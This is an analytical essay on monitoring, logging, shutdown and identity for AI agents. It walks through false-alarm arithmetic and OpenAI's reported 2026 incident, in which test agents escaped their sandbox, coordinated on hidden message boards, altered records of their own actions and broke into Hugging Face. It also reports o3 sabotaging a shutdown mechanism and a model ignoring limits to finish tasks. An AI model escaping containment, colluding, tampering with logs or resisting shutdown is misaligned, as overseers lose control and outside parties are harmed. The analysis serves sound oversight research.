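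The most intrusive kind of monitoring combines data on the activity of many agents. If several shops' pricing agents collude, each agent's price changes look normal on their own, but the changes may be suspiciously correlated across agents. Similarly, one agent moving money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could crash a market. A monitor can detect these patterns only if it can identify which agents dealt with one another, which is one use for the identifiers discussed earlier.

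Chan and colleagues also want monitors to flag agents that acquire a lot of influence, for example by making very large payments, using a lot of computing power or running many subagents. A mistake by such an agent would do more damage, even though none of these activities is harmful in itself. The deployer could pause the agent until the user confirms the activity, as a bank does when it suspects fraud.

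A deployer can monitor an agent without storing records of its actions. The deployer's software can check each action and discard the data unless it flags a problem, so that only flagged activity reaches the deployer's staff and, in serious cases, the authorities. But because the software checks each action immediately, it can catch only problems that are recognisable at that point. It works best with clear rules, such as a list of permitted tools. Less obvious problems may become visible only when someone studies the logs, and the deployer can then write new rules to catch them. A deployer that stores nothing cannot improve its monitoring this way.

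### Agents that people run themselves

These measures are easiest when a deployer runs the agent, because the deployer already handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no deployer. A user can also build an agent from parts supplied by several companies, each of which handles only a fragment of the activity that seems too minor to monitor.

As with identifiers, Chan and colleagues look to cloud companies and tool providers to fill the gap. A cloud company can notice a very large group of agents because the group uses so much computing power. But the company can't tell from the amount of computing power alone whether a customer is running agents or something else, such as a weather forecast, and if it looks more closely, it may learn a lot about the customer's business.

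Tool providers can record what agents do with their tools, whoever runs the agents. A bank, for example, has a record of every payment made through its systems. Providers can also set conditions for using their official software interfaces, which many users will choose because they are more convenient than having an agent click through pages made for people.

Neither arrangement covers a single agent that runs on a home computer and only reads open websites. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought deployers probably accounted for a substantial share of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. If downloadable models get closer to the best ones, that share will probably fall.

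### From an alert to a shutdown

Suppose a travel company's agent is rebooking passengers after a cancelled flight and has started four subagents. A hotel has asked for the guests' names, and one subagent prepares an email to the hotel and attaches a file with the guests' passport numbers.

The harness sends each proposed action to a monitor, a second AI model, before carrying it out. The monitor compares the email with the hotel's request and flags the attachment. The company's software then alerts an employee, who sees the email, the request and the steps that led to the email.

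The company has to decide whether the agent waits during this review. OpenAI expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor's flag, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour before it is paused. An agent that acts once a second would take 3,600 actions in that time. This may be tolerable in a well-sealed test, but nobody can recall the passport numbers once the email has gone, so the travel company should hold the email until the review is done.

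If the employee finds a real problem, the company may have to stop the agent. Shavit and colleagues consider shutdown a crude but necessary last resort. They want users to be able to stop the whole agent or just one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing a credit card. They warn that a sudden stop can leave work half done. An agent arranging a meeting for five people, for example, might have sent only two invitations. They suggest that agents prepare for this, perhaps with an automatic message telling the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. In some emergencies, stopping a faulty agent could do more harm than letting it continue.

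The travel company's agent may already have cancelled old bookings without making new ones, so its fallback could be to give staff a list of stranded passengers. The company also has to stop the four subagents, which may keep running after the main agent ends. It can do this reliably only if each subagent was recorded when it started. The safest order is probably to block new subagents, withdraw all the group's credentials and then end the programs one by one.

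### Ten thousand false alarms

Human review is difficult because false alarms can far outnumber harmful actions. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Reviewers would have to check about 10,000 flagged actions a day to find the nine or ten harmful ones among them.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
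|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 | 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | about 990,000 |

The monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for 9 or 10 true ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,050 is real. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 334 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. They would have good reason to expect each alarm to be false, and might pay as little attention as Anthropic's testers did after 50 permission requests.

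Improving the catch rate would barely help, because even a monitor that caught every harmful action would add, on average, only one true alarm every two days. If the company cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, it would have 9,000 fewer false alarms. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, would still raise about 4,000 false alarms at this scale.

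Narrower targeting makes a bigger difference. Suppose the company monitors only the 20,000 actions a day that send something outside, spend money or delete data, and that nine of the ten harmful actions are among them. The monitor raises about 200 false alarms and 8 or 9 true ones a day, so one alarm in 24 is real and one person can review them all. But the company misses about one more harmful action a day. It also has to guess correctly which actions lead to harm, and an agent that only reads files may be preparing to do something worse.

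Another option is a second automated check. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system at OpenAI in which monitors pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. If such an investigator dismissed 98% of the false alarms in the example, 200 would remain, but it would probably dismiss some real alarms too.

Grouping alarms by task also helps. If all ten harmful actions belong to the same agent run, the monitor needs to flag only one of them for a reviewer to find the rest. It would almost never miss all ten if its errors were independent, but a monitor that misclassifies one action is likely to misclassify similar ones.

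### Cost and shared weaknesses

In 2023, Shavit and colleagues warned that a monitor as large as the agent it watches could double the computing power needed. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated a much lower overhead of roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI requires monitoring for training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. According to The Next Web, OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the full cost.

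The white paper also warns that the monitor may share the agent's weaknesses. If both run on the same or similar models, a web page that misleads one may mislead the other. A model from a different company might make different mistakes, but the deployer would then have to send its users' activity to that company. The monitor may also accept bad reasons the agent has written down. AISI's reviewing model, for example, missed more violations when it could read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions.

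### The Hugging Face incident: what OpenAI noticed, and when

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they had access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Many of them used it to exchange messages and to get online. The report's account begins earlier, with other training runs in May.

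| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another in the store, then reached the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A security alert led staff to the test and the message board; they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found an unauthorised administrator, took the store offline and withdrew the agents' credentials |
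| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the tests and trace the attack to OpenAI |

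In June, an alert from OpenAI's monitors led staff to the right test. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, and in early July the leaders responsible for such incidents still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. One difficulty was probably that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alert about an apparent attack looked less unusual than it would have elsewhere.

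The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. OpenAI linked the two incidents only when it compared evidence with Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack ended. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files, and had found the name of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

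Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. It then found another version still in use and shut that down on 29 July. The company is now building software that can stop every test of a given type at once.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents had been online since 8 July, but OpenAI is assessing its own monitor against an incident it has already studied. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the better monitor, because it requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it.

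The incident also gives some support to targeted monitoring. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A monitor that focused on long runs on unsolved tasks would have covered much of the activity, though OpenAI worked this out only afterwards.

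### A paused model returns under monitoring

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different kind of monitor, which the company had already built for another model. That model, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, was designed to work alone for very long periods. When staff began to use it, it sometimes ignored limits to finish a task, and it kept trying when it met obstacles that had usually stopped earlier models, so OpenAI paused access.

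Controls that judged one action at a time had worked poorly. The new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions as it grows, pauses the session if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and alerts the user. The user can then review the session and let the model continue if the alarm was false. The monitor is a working version of Kaptein and colleagues' proposal to judge actions by the path that led to them.

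Users are sensible reviewers because they know best what the task was for. But they also want it finished, so they may dismiss an alarm. When an action could harm someone else, a reviewer with no stake in the task would be safer.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It gives no figures, and the model did not always misbehave again in the replays. One miss was a command that would have ended every program the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the "minor" rating was partly due to luck.

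OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, on 20 July, reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since. That same day, it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Both can be true because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on staff's coding work rather than on training and tests.

### Kolt's objections

Kolt doubts that monitoring will work as well for AI agents as it does for human ones. An employer can review an employee's work every few months because a person does a limited amount in that time. AI agents act much faster, and one company may run thousands of them. People also delegate work they can't judge themselves, and an AI agent may produce work that even human experts can't readily assess. Finally, monitoring detects misconduct but doesn't prevent it.

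Automated monitoring largely resolves the objection about speed, but it is less effective against the one about scale, because the number of alarms grows with the number of actions. If the company in the invented example doubled its agents' activity, it would need twice as many reviewers or a monitor with half the rate of false alarms.

When an agent's work is hard to judge, a monitor can check its conduct instead. A person who can't follow a mathematical proof can still see that the agent used someone else's password while writing it. In the Hugging Face case, the monitor would only have needed to detect that an agent was online when it shouldn't have been, without judging whether it had solved its cybersecurity task. Checking conduct doesn't help if the harm lies in the work itself, such as bad medical advice given without breaking any rules.

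Monitoring can prevent harm only if it happens early enough. A monitor can prevent a leak by checking an email before the harness sends it, but not by reading the log an hour later. Large harms tend to take many steps, so detecting one step late may still be early enough to prevent the next. The agents in OpenAI's tests left their first notes two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Kolt's objection does hold against monitoring that nobody is obliged to act on, which describes OpenAI's arrangements in June fairly well.

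### Privacy and control

A detailed record of what an agent does is close to a record of its user, and monitoring and logging collect many such records in a few places. Chan and colleagues point out that the logs may count as personal data under European law, for instance when an agent has access to a user's files. They also worry that governments or deployers could use monitoring and logging for unjustified surveillance.

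The risk is greater with the companies that supply computing power. A few of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. If their security is poor, thieves could also get the data. Chan and colleagues suggest letting users or trustees decide who may use the data, and publishing more about governments' requests for it. Those measures would restrain an honest company, but they depend on the company to report what it does.

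A short storage period protects people more reliably, because nobody can steal or demand a deleted record. But if OpenAI had deleted its records after 72 hours, the records of the attack on Hugging Face would have been gone by 17 July, three days before OpenAI knew it needed them. OpenAI could keep these records with little risk to anyone's privacy because they were about tests rather than customers' lives. This is a good argument for keeping test records for a long time and personal records for a much shorter time, with an exception for anything a monitor has flagged.

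A company that can pause an agent also has power over the person who relies on it. A false alarm might stop someone's rent payment or job application. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could request human review when a deployer blocks their agent. At 10,000 false alarms a day, handling complaints about even a small proportion of them would require a large staff, which is another reason for narrow targeting.

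### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from the company's records (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing but paid them no fee. They had a copy of the agents' main message board, from which they recovered more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and reasoning of one agent's run.

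The researchers traced messages to the runs that wrote and read them, and found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also follow the influence of one agent, which sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that led back to it. To check how complete the records were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the records captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

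The records also showed why the agents did it, though the two reports emphasize different reasons. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored, since many already believed their task was impossible.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A large share of the agents stopped together early on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden alterations. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately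 see. The two statements may concern different runs, but deployers would still benefit from keeping a record that the agent can't access.

The researchers also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct was malicious. Shavit and colleagues feared this weakness in monitors, but it also affects investigators who read logs.

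The researchers' access to records also affected their findings. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They substantially revised their report after OpenAI added a much broader set. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves, and OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

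The scope was limited too. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation, so the researchers didn't check its account of how it responded to the alerts. OpenAI says it hired other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to also establish whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months.

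The figure of 1,200 agents counts each run as one agent, which was practical but didn't always fit the records. Agents chose their own names on the board, and two with the same task both used names beginning with "PHASEONE". The researchers first took the word for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. Some agents' computing environments were also reset while they worked, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. Its messages stayed on the board, so the board and the transcript showed different histories for the same agent.

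Joining records is even harder across companies. A server name, some credentials and an outside account connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's, but they led only to OpenAI, not to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues add that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents if one continues another's work, for example when a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory. Proposals for logging assume that someone can combine all these records and tell which ones belong to the same agent.

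## What counts as one agent: copies, swarms and changing models

To sort records by agent, an investigator has to decide where one agent ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case where this is nearly impossible. In 2030, an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent offers to speed up a user's home internet. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself. Some test the connection, while others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, a model from another company. A group of cheap open-source Qwen agents examines the router and looks for other access points nearby. After twenty minutes, Alexa, which manages the household's devices, reports that the connection could be 60% better. The user declines to look at the technical details.

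Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the user's door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which is a crime under the main American law against hacking. One or more of the AI agents had found routers with a known weakness or a default password and used them, without forcing their way in. The user asks Claude to investigate and learns that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with AI agents of its own, and that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. MeshBoost denies responsibility, the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims that build of Claude.

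The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. The Qwen agents might also count as agents, or just as tools that the others used.

### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity links an AI's action to a human or organisation that a court can hold to account. Arbel and colleagues compare it to banks' checks on their customers, which tie each payment to a known person. In one version of their story, the culprit is a user who got an instance of GPT-7 past its safety training and told it to hijack home networks. GPT-7 started 15 Qwen agents, which set a trap for an innocent Claude. With thin identity, the police could find that user without deciding whether the Qwen agents were one agent or fifteen.

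Thick identity means distinguishing AI agents from one another as lasting units, each with coherent goals. It matters if the law tries to influence an AI agent directly, such as by taking its money or withdrawing its licence, because the penalty has to reach whatever made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the killing or if the company could easily have prevented it. But the employee knows their own plans and can simply stop, so a legal system that could punish only Walmart couldn't punish the person best placed to prevent the crime. People who use AI agents are often in Walmart's position. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading doesn't choose the venue or the guests. The agent's goals come from its training, its standing instructions, the request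 and its surroundings, and no human fully controls that mixture.

The analogy is only partly convincing. An AI developer can, however imperfectly, run an agent through thousands of simulations before release and retrain it after an incident, while Walmart can't do either with an employee. Making the humans pay should therefore achieve more with AI agents than with employees. It achieves least when developers and deployers were careful and the user didn't know what was happening, which may have been true in the network case.

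A penalty has to match the agents' goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and everyone blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is happy as long as one of them, no matter which, gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and may give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case, but as one in the second, punishing both for what either does.

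Two copies of a model could resemble either pair of twins, and nobody can tell which from the fact that they are copies.

### Why agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues identify six difficulties, of which swarms are the most obvious. People usually pick out an agent by looking for a set of beliefs and desires that work together, and it is hard to say whether 17 copies with 17 tasks have one such set or many. Kimi K2.5, a current model, can already direct up to 100 subagents, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face was much larger.

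The problem is harder when different models cooperate. In the network case, agents from several companies worked as a team. Grouping them by maker would split up the team, but to group them by purpose, an investigator has to know what MeshBoost's agents were trying to do.

Agents also change while they run. An assistant may get new weights in March, a new prompt in April and new memories every day. If it caused harm in January and a court rules in June, only its name may still be the same. This resembles the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

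Other agents don't last long enough to change. The Qwen agents had disappeared months before anyone looked for them, while a business agent might run for years. A rule designed for one will probably work poorly for the other.

Copying an agent can make it unclear who must keep its promises, a problem the law doesn't face with people. A developer can copy an agent's weights alone, its weights and prompt, or both of these and its whole conversation so far. Suppose an agent promises to pay a hotel $500 and someone then makes a full copy of it. Both now have the promise in their records, but the hotel is owed only one payment, and the records don't show which of them should make it.

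The sixth difficulty is that observers can't reliably tell what goal an agent is pursuing. Whether two instances behave alike doesn't establish whether they share a goal, and researchers can't yet read an agent's goals from its weights. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model can give different outputs for the same input. An agent's behaviour therefore can't be used to identify it, and a court would still lack sufficient evidence even if the other five difficulties were solved.

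### Weights, instance, thread, persona or group

Chalmers takes up a closely related philosophical question in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He argues that people who talk to a language model are dealing with a "quasi-agent", which has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and asks what that quasi-agent is. He wants to understand these systems, whereas a judge would want to stop whatever approved the illegal route from doing it again, but both would consider much the same candidates for the agent.

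One candidate for the agent is the model's weights. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers rejects this option because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different settings. The weights are also the wrong unit for the judge, because a ban on Claude 6.1 would take the assistant away from every household that uses it but leave GPT-7 and the Qwen agents untouched.

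The hardware is a worse candidate. One step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once. If the judge seized the chip, other users would lose their assistants. Being spread across machines doesn't make the assistant unreal. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though many machines run it.

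The remaining candidates are defined by the conversation. One is the instance, regardless of which machines run it. But a deployer may switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a chain of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the instance because a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and draws on them when it processes later tokens. They calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, reaches its 101st token, it has 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to the tokens before. These links carry much more information than the text of the conversation. A new model that takes over starts with the text and has to compute its own intermediate results. Beckmann and Butlin also use the links to answer the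 philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that too little connects one step of a conversation to the next for anything to persist.

The figure shows that a lot of information passes through an instance, but not that the instance has goals of its own. Treating the thread as the agent has a practical advantage for governance, because permissions and responsibility would survive a change of model. If every new model counted as a new agent, a deployer could erase an agent's record by updating its model. Neither candidate works for the swarm, which had at least 18 threads.

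Another possibility is the persona, the character a model adopts, such as a helpful assistant. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal numbers that correspond to character traits, and call them persona vectors. They have also found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it broadly malicious in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that a mind might consist of every stretch of conversation in which one model has the same persona. This view would suit a regulator who wants a remedy to reach a malicious persona wherever it appears. However, *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that controlling a recurring disposition is different from finding one subject that persists. Similarly, a drug that cures a thousand patients of the same illness is still treating a thousand people.

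*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that characters emerge from the exchange between user and model rather than existing inside the model, and compares them to characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons. This is plausible for a chatbot that someone talks to every evening, but it explains little about 17 copies that never speak to a user.

Arbel and colleagues themselves propose counting a group of agents that shares goals as one agent. Such a group may include agents from several companies and exclude an exact copy with different goals. It is the right unit for deterrence, as the twins show, but also the hardest to observe. No candidate suits every purpose, because developers retrain weights, deployers end threads, and a fine would have to reach whatever has the goals. Beckmann and Butlin also accept that there may be no single correct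 answer.

What counts as one agent may depend partly on how developers build and describe their systems. *The Artificial Self* argues that design choices are already shaping which identities AI systems adopt, though people have less influence over this than many think. *This Is So Claude!* describes experiments on whether models can see themselves in six ways, such as weights, one instance or a collective, and whether this changes their behaviour.

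Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment that suggests it might. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when researchers replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down". Several models resisted more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Perhaps these models treat the survival of a copy as their own survival. But small changes in wording can affect a model for many reasons, and replacing "yourself" with "the machine" made a difference only for o3.

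The question already affects company policy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise will reassure a model only if its goals are tied to its weights and not, for example, to a conversation, which storing the weights would not preserve.

### An identity that outlasts the model

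A deployer could also decide what has to stay the same instead of trying to discover it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, describe an agent's identity as a written contract, with numbered versions, that is separate from the model, the harness and the machine. The contract has six parts:

I = (C, L, Q, V, O, G)

C is the agent's name and core properties, L is its origins and relationships, Q is its mission and commitments, V is its values and which take priority in a conflict, and O is its usual ways of working. G specifies who may change the rest. Under this contract, an assistant that moves from Claude to GPT is the same agent if its contract moves with it, and a stranger doesn't change its identity by telling it to adopt a new mission.

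Zhao and Zhao tested whether agents fulfil such contracts. They wrote 16 invented identities, installed each on three versions of GPT-5.6, and asked each of the 48 combinations 32 questions, which gave 1,536 answers. When they asked directly for the agent's "parent", the identity that came before it, all 48 answers contained the right name. But only one of the 48 answers contained it when they asked for a four-sentence self-portrait that included where the agent came from, while 39 contained the label of the software the agent ran in.

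Part of this gap probably comes from the wording, because "where do you come from" isn't clearly a question about a parent. In a follow-up with eight identities, naming the requested items in the questions raised the number of portraits with all three identifiers from none to seven. The grading is also uncertain, because a Claude model gave scores averaging 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's for the same answers to questions about half of the identities. Still, a fact that an agent can recite on request may play little part in how it presents itself.

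The study didn't follow an agent through a change of model, which is the case the contract is meant for. It also doesn't cover how an agent would prove its identity to outsiders. A contract can't give an agent thick identity just by stating its goals. Two agents could have the same contract and act on it differently, so someone would have to check their behaviour against it.

### What each proposal takes the agent to be

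Proposals for identifiers, readable reasoning, limits and logs need different things from "the agent".

| Proposal | What it takes the agent to be | Must the agent persist? | Must someone tell copies apart? | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Whatever holds the credential | No, but the record of who answers for it must | Only if copies have different users or permissions | An agent gives a false name, as the unclaimed Claude may have done |
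| Readable reasoning | One run with one chain of thought | No, but its text must | Yes, because each copy reasons separately | Three subagents buy a non-refundable fare that none of them decided to accept |
| Limits on actions | Everything that acts under one permission | Until the permission ends | No for a shared spending cap; yes for a single approval | Two agents keep within their own limits but break a rule together |
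| Logs and monitoring | One run with one transcript | No, but the log must | Yes, to establish which copy did what | A reset erases part of a transcript while the agent's messages remain |

Most of these proposals don't need the agent to be long-lived if somebody keeps a lasting record of it. None of them needs the agent to have goals of its own. As long as courts treat software as an instrument of its user, they can also hold that user responsible without having to count agents.

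### Whether permissions and logs need more than thin identity

Enforcing a permission seems to require little information about an agent's identity. A card company that enforces a $60 cap has to know whose money it is and how much is left. It doesn't need to know whether the four subagents spending the money have the same goal.

Logs must record slightly more. To trace how the attack on Hugging Face spread, investigators needed a label for each run as well as OpenAI's name. Such a label is still much less than thick identity, because it implies nothing about goals and can expire with the run. Software can also issue millions of labels, but nobody could investigate the goals behind each one. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities at companies, which outnumbered human ones by 144 to 1.

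Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity more strictly, as a continuing match between what an agent is declared to be and what it does. A deployer can still check this by comparing the agent's logged actions with its declared purpose, without deciding whether the agent has goals in any deeper sense.

Thin identity isn't enough for choosing a remedy. After the Hugging Face attack, the transcripts showed which runs had taken part, but couldn't show by themselves whether the tendency to attack came from the weights, the instructions or the nature of the test. What should be shut down depends on the cause. A company can partly identify the cause by experiment, for example by running the same weights on other tasks.

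Choosing a monitor raises a similar problem. A deployer that uses one copy of a model to watch another hopes the two will behave like the indifferent twins. If both copies pursue only the task's success, the monitor may let violations through, as Anna covers for Betty. Here too the deployer doesn't need a theory of identity. It can plant known violations and compare how many a copy catches with how many an unrelated model catches.

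So permissions and logs require thin identity and a label for each run. Thick identity is necessary only for laws meant to deter the agent itself.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. It is meant to provide both kinds of identity. The A-corp would be a new kind of legal person, which is anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are already legal persons, and the status doesn't imply that they have feelings. The European Parliament suggested extending legal personhood to machines in 2017, through a category of "electronic persons".

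The owners would have to register, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. A shop dealing with an A-corp would see its number but wouldn't normally need to know who owned it, much as a shop that accepts a credit card can leave the cardholder's details with the bank.

Each official act of an A-corp would need a digital certificate. The owner would give the main key to a managing agent, which could then issue narrower permissions. In the network case, one copy of Claude might be allowed to inspect the settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the certificate and the permission without needing to know whether the two copies are the same agent. The law would treat anything done under the certificate as the A-corp's act. The A-corp couldn't blame a subagent, because the law wouldn't recognise any unit smaller than the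 A-corp.

An A-corp would also own assets, including money and computing power, and would pay damages from them. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. They could owe more if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with theirs, ordered the harm or built the agent carelessly.

Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary registration is enough. Some businesses would insist on dealing with A-corps so that they have someone to sue if a deal goes wrong, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers partners who can't be identified. They would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take important actions in public, and require businesses to check that agents are registered, perhaps starting with finance, health care and infrastructure. The legal step may be smaller than it sounds, since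 Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software.

The design works well for thin identity wherever an agent has to show the certificate. If the household's A-corp had paid MeshBoost, the signature on the payment would lead back to the owner. But an agent can, without showing a certificate, break into a neighbour's router that has a default password. Arbel and colleagues write that without a certificate, an A-corp has legally done nothing. That rule is sensible for contracts, but if courts applied it to trespass, an agent could protect its A-corp by not showing the certificate. The victim would still need network logs to connect the intrusion to the owner.

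### Whether incentives would make an A-corp coherent

Arbel and colleagues make a bolder claim about thick identity. They expect A-corps to sort agents into groups that share goals, because every agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve anything. They don't want courts to do this sorting.

Suppose a Claude instance holds the main key and has to book a flight to Istanbul. Another instance, whose user wants to go to Copenhagen, asks to help. If the first instance shares the key, the second may spend the money on a flight to Copenhagen, and no court will undo the purchase, because the certificate was valid. So the first instance might start by letting the second only look up taxi prices, and give it more authority once it has proved reliable. The second accepts because it has no money of its own. Agents with the same goals should therefore end up with the most control, as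 founders of a company do, while others do limited work in return for a share of the resources.

Some managing agents will misjudge their partners. Their A-corps will waste money on conflicting goals until they can't pay for the computing power they need to run. The A-corps that survive will probably be coherent, and they will probably obey the law to avoid losing resources to damages.

Kolt's doubts about incentives apply here. An A-corp would address one of them, that software earns no salary, by giving agents something to earn and lose. Arbel and colleagues also respond to the criticism that they treat software as human. They claim only that agents adjust to unfavorable conditions, as bacteria do when they move away from toxins. They say an agent already moves its work to the cloud when the local hardware is slow. They have built an online simulation in which language models respond to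 changing legal penalties, but the article gives no results from it.

That reply shows that penalties could work without fear or pain, but not that they will. Slow hardware hinders an agent immediately, while a lawsuit may come months later and can deter only an agent that foresees it. An agent that mistakes a real network for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, will see no reason to expect a fine. An agent with a single task may not need money after it finishes, so even a fine it expects might not matter to it.

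A fine also can't take more than the A-corp owns. Suppose breaking into a network is worth $3,000 to an A-corp and does $50,000 of damage, with a 50% chance that someone traces it. If the A-corp owns $10,000, it can expect to lose 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, so it should refrain. If it owns only $4,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and the break-in pays. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may take out an A-corp's assets as dividends, which would further weaken the incentive to refrain. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would help.

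Selection may favour harm. If the chance of being traced falls to 1%, and 1,000 A-corps that each own $10,000 try the break-in, about ten will lose everything and the other 990 will gain $3,000 each. The survivors may be coherent, but most will be lawbreakers. Selection also takes many rounds, so it can't prevent a disaster that happens once.

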